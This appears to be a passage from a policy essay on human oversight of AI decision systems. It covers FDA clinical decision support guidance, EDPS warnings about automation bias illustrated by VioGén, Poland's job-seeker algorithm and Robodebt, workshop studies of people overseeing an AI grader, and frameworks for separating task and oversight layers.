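Software that meets all four criteria is not regulated as a device, so the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's. It is therefore important that clinicians actually review the recommendations, but many of the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment apparently did not check GPT-4's reasoning closely. In its guidance, the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations.

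The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on January 29, 2026, making a minor correction to a version from earlier that month. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, it permits software to give a single recommendation more explicitly than the 2022 version did. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This allows for recommendation-driven support. Spitzer's results suggest that a ranked list of options isn't necessarily safer.

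The FDA's guidance comes close to distinguishing the two hospitals, but it classifies software by the type of data it analyzes, not by whether the radiologist or the software judges first. If a radiologist writes down her findings and software turns them into a draft report with a recommended diagnosis, the FDA may leave the software unregulated. Software that analyzes the image itself is a medical device, even if it hides its output until the radiologist has committed to a diagnosis.

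The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper. The paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Holding developers responsible is reasonable for faults that no single doctor could detect, but it would not settle who is responsible for a particular diagnosis. Liu and Wu's experiment also weakly suggests that doctors do worse when told they share responsibility with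 developers.

### Four mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, four of which directly concern design.

A decision can be automated in practice even if a person supervises it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust it, so the figure doesn't prove that they had stopped using their own judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) still advises organizations to treat a system as automated by default if people rely heavily on its recommendations.

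Organizations also assume that people who are allowed to override a system are able to. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisors could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An override button would have met the formal requirement without solving these problems.

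A third assumption, that explanations improve oversight, does not always hold. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. This is a problem for both the EU and US rules, which rely on giving overseers information they can interpret.

Finally, organizations assume that overseers will share the goals of oversight. Australia's Robodebt program, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices when the figures didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many skipped a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't.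 They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A hospital that tracks how many drafts its radiologists accept could similarly weaken their oversight.

The EDPS goes further than Article 14 by suggesting that organizations could ask overseers to record their own decision before they see the system's, at least where time allows, because this makes automation bias easier to detect.

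### What overseers asked for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to oversee an AI and then design a better screen for the job. They held workshops with two groups of computer science students and two groups of psychology researchers. Each group had three people, all of whom had graded student work before, and met for two two-hour sessions.

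In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check the points that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They had a sample solution and heard that university rules required a human overseer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's, but they soon found this hopeless. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. Afterward, they thought it would be better to check only some answers, such as those with full or zero points, or those of students who had narrowly failed.

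In the second session, the groups drew their ideal interface on paper. Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions and drawings:

| Need | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Clear tasks and responsibilities | No "accept" button for each answer, so that overseers don't slip back into grading |
| Insight into the AI | Confidence scores, and highlights on the parts of an answer that decided the points |
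| A meaningful contribution | A focus on the answers where the AI most needs help |
| Collaboration | Sharing odd answers with other overseers, or discussing the grading with the AI |

Article 14 directly addresses only insight into the AI. The participants' need for a clear role and worthwhile work could affect safety as well as comfort if bored overseers pay less attention. One participant looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience than others in the group. Another mostly took points away and felt bad about it.

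The workshops show what twelve people wanted, but the researchers did not measure whether it would help them catch errors. Some of the ideas could backfire. Sorting answers by the AI's confidence would push its confident mistakes to the bottom of the list. Without an "accept" button, an unread answer may look the same as a checked one. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a humanlike AI colleague, which some participants wanted, could increase bias.

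The participants' frustration also suggests a problem for human-first designs. Having people grade an answer themselves is the surest way to get an independent judgment, but it feels like wasted effort to people who have been told that the AI already graded it. They might feel differently if grading were their job from the start and the AI only checked their grades, but the workshops didn't test that arrangement.

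### Separating the work from its oversight

The participants confused two jobs that Gaube and colleagues try to separate in their framework. The *task layer* contains the work, and the *oversight layer* monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Each layer has its own goals, people, technology and organization.

In their radiology example, a program looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In the task layer, the program highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding, while a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the scan and decides what to do. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the program's performance. Software helps them by recording diagnoses and flagging possible mistakes.

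A radiologist works in both layers when she overrides the program on a particular scan. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. If the radiologist notices repeated false alarms, she can report them, and a committee can limit the program to certain groups of patients.

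This division of labor would have suited the sepsis model at the University of Michigan, because no individual doctor could measure how poorly it performed. Either hospital's workflow could serve as the task layer, so the framework doesn't settle the choice between them. Gaube and colleagues have turned the framework into a template and tried it in four fields. In hiring, the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they show that the template can reveal gaps in a plan but not that it reduces harm.

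### What "in the loop" can hide

Rules and product descriptions often summarize all this as keeping a "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues call misleading uses of this phrase humanwashing and trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you information and usually expects no action. In a control loop, such as the one between a remote robot and its operator, the machine sends information to the operator, who sends instructions back. A hospital could use the same phrase for someone who receives a copy of a decision and for someone who can change it.

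The phrase can also have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives companies a reason to mention a human, even one with little influence, because they may then owe the people affected less of an explanation.

They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect, which is a better test than asking whether a person is present. A developer who approves permission prompts, for example, is present but decides little about the agent's work as a whole. Article 14 doesn't use the word "loop". It does require a power to override, but that doesn't ensure that anyone is in a position to use it.

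### Duties an inspector can check

Legal duties that apply to the system itself have practical advantages. An inspector can examine a product before it goes on sale and confirm that it has a stop function, clear instructions and a way to reverse its output. The provider can meet these duties without knowing how every hospital will use the product. Standards make this easier, because EU law presumes that a system that conforms to a published standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

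A duty to exercise independent judgment is harder to enforce. An inspector can't see whether a radiologist thought about a scan before signing the report, and nobody may know for months whether she was right. A strict rule might also add paperwork rather than thought, with clinicians typing a token diagnosis to unlock the AI's answer.

Regulators can audit overseers' decisions by their results. The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how heavily overseers depend on a system and whether they do better when they judge a case before seeing the system's output. It also describes security-screening software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells the screener whether she caught them. A hospital could do the same with known AI errors, provided it removed them before they could affect a patient. The law can also combine the two kinds of duty, making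 the provider responsible for a system that people can oversee and the deployer responsible for showing that its own staff do oversee it. The FDA's testing requirement for image-reading software shows that a legal duty can depend on human performance as well as on a machine's features.
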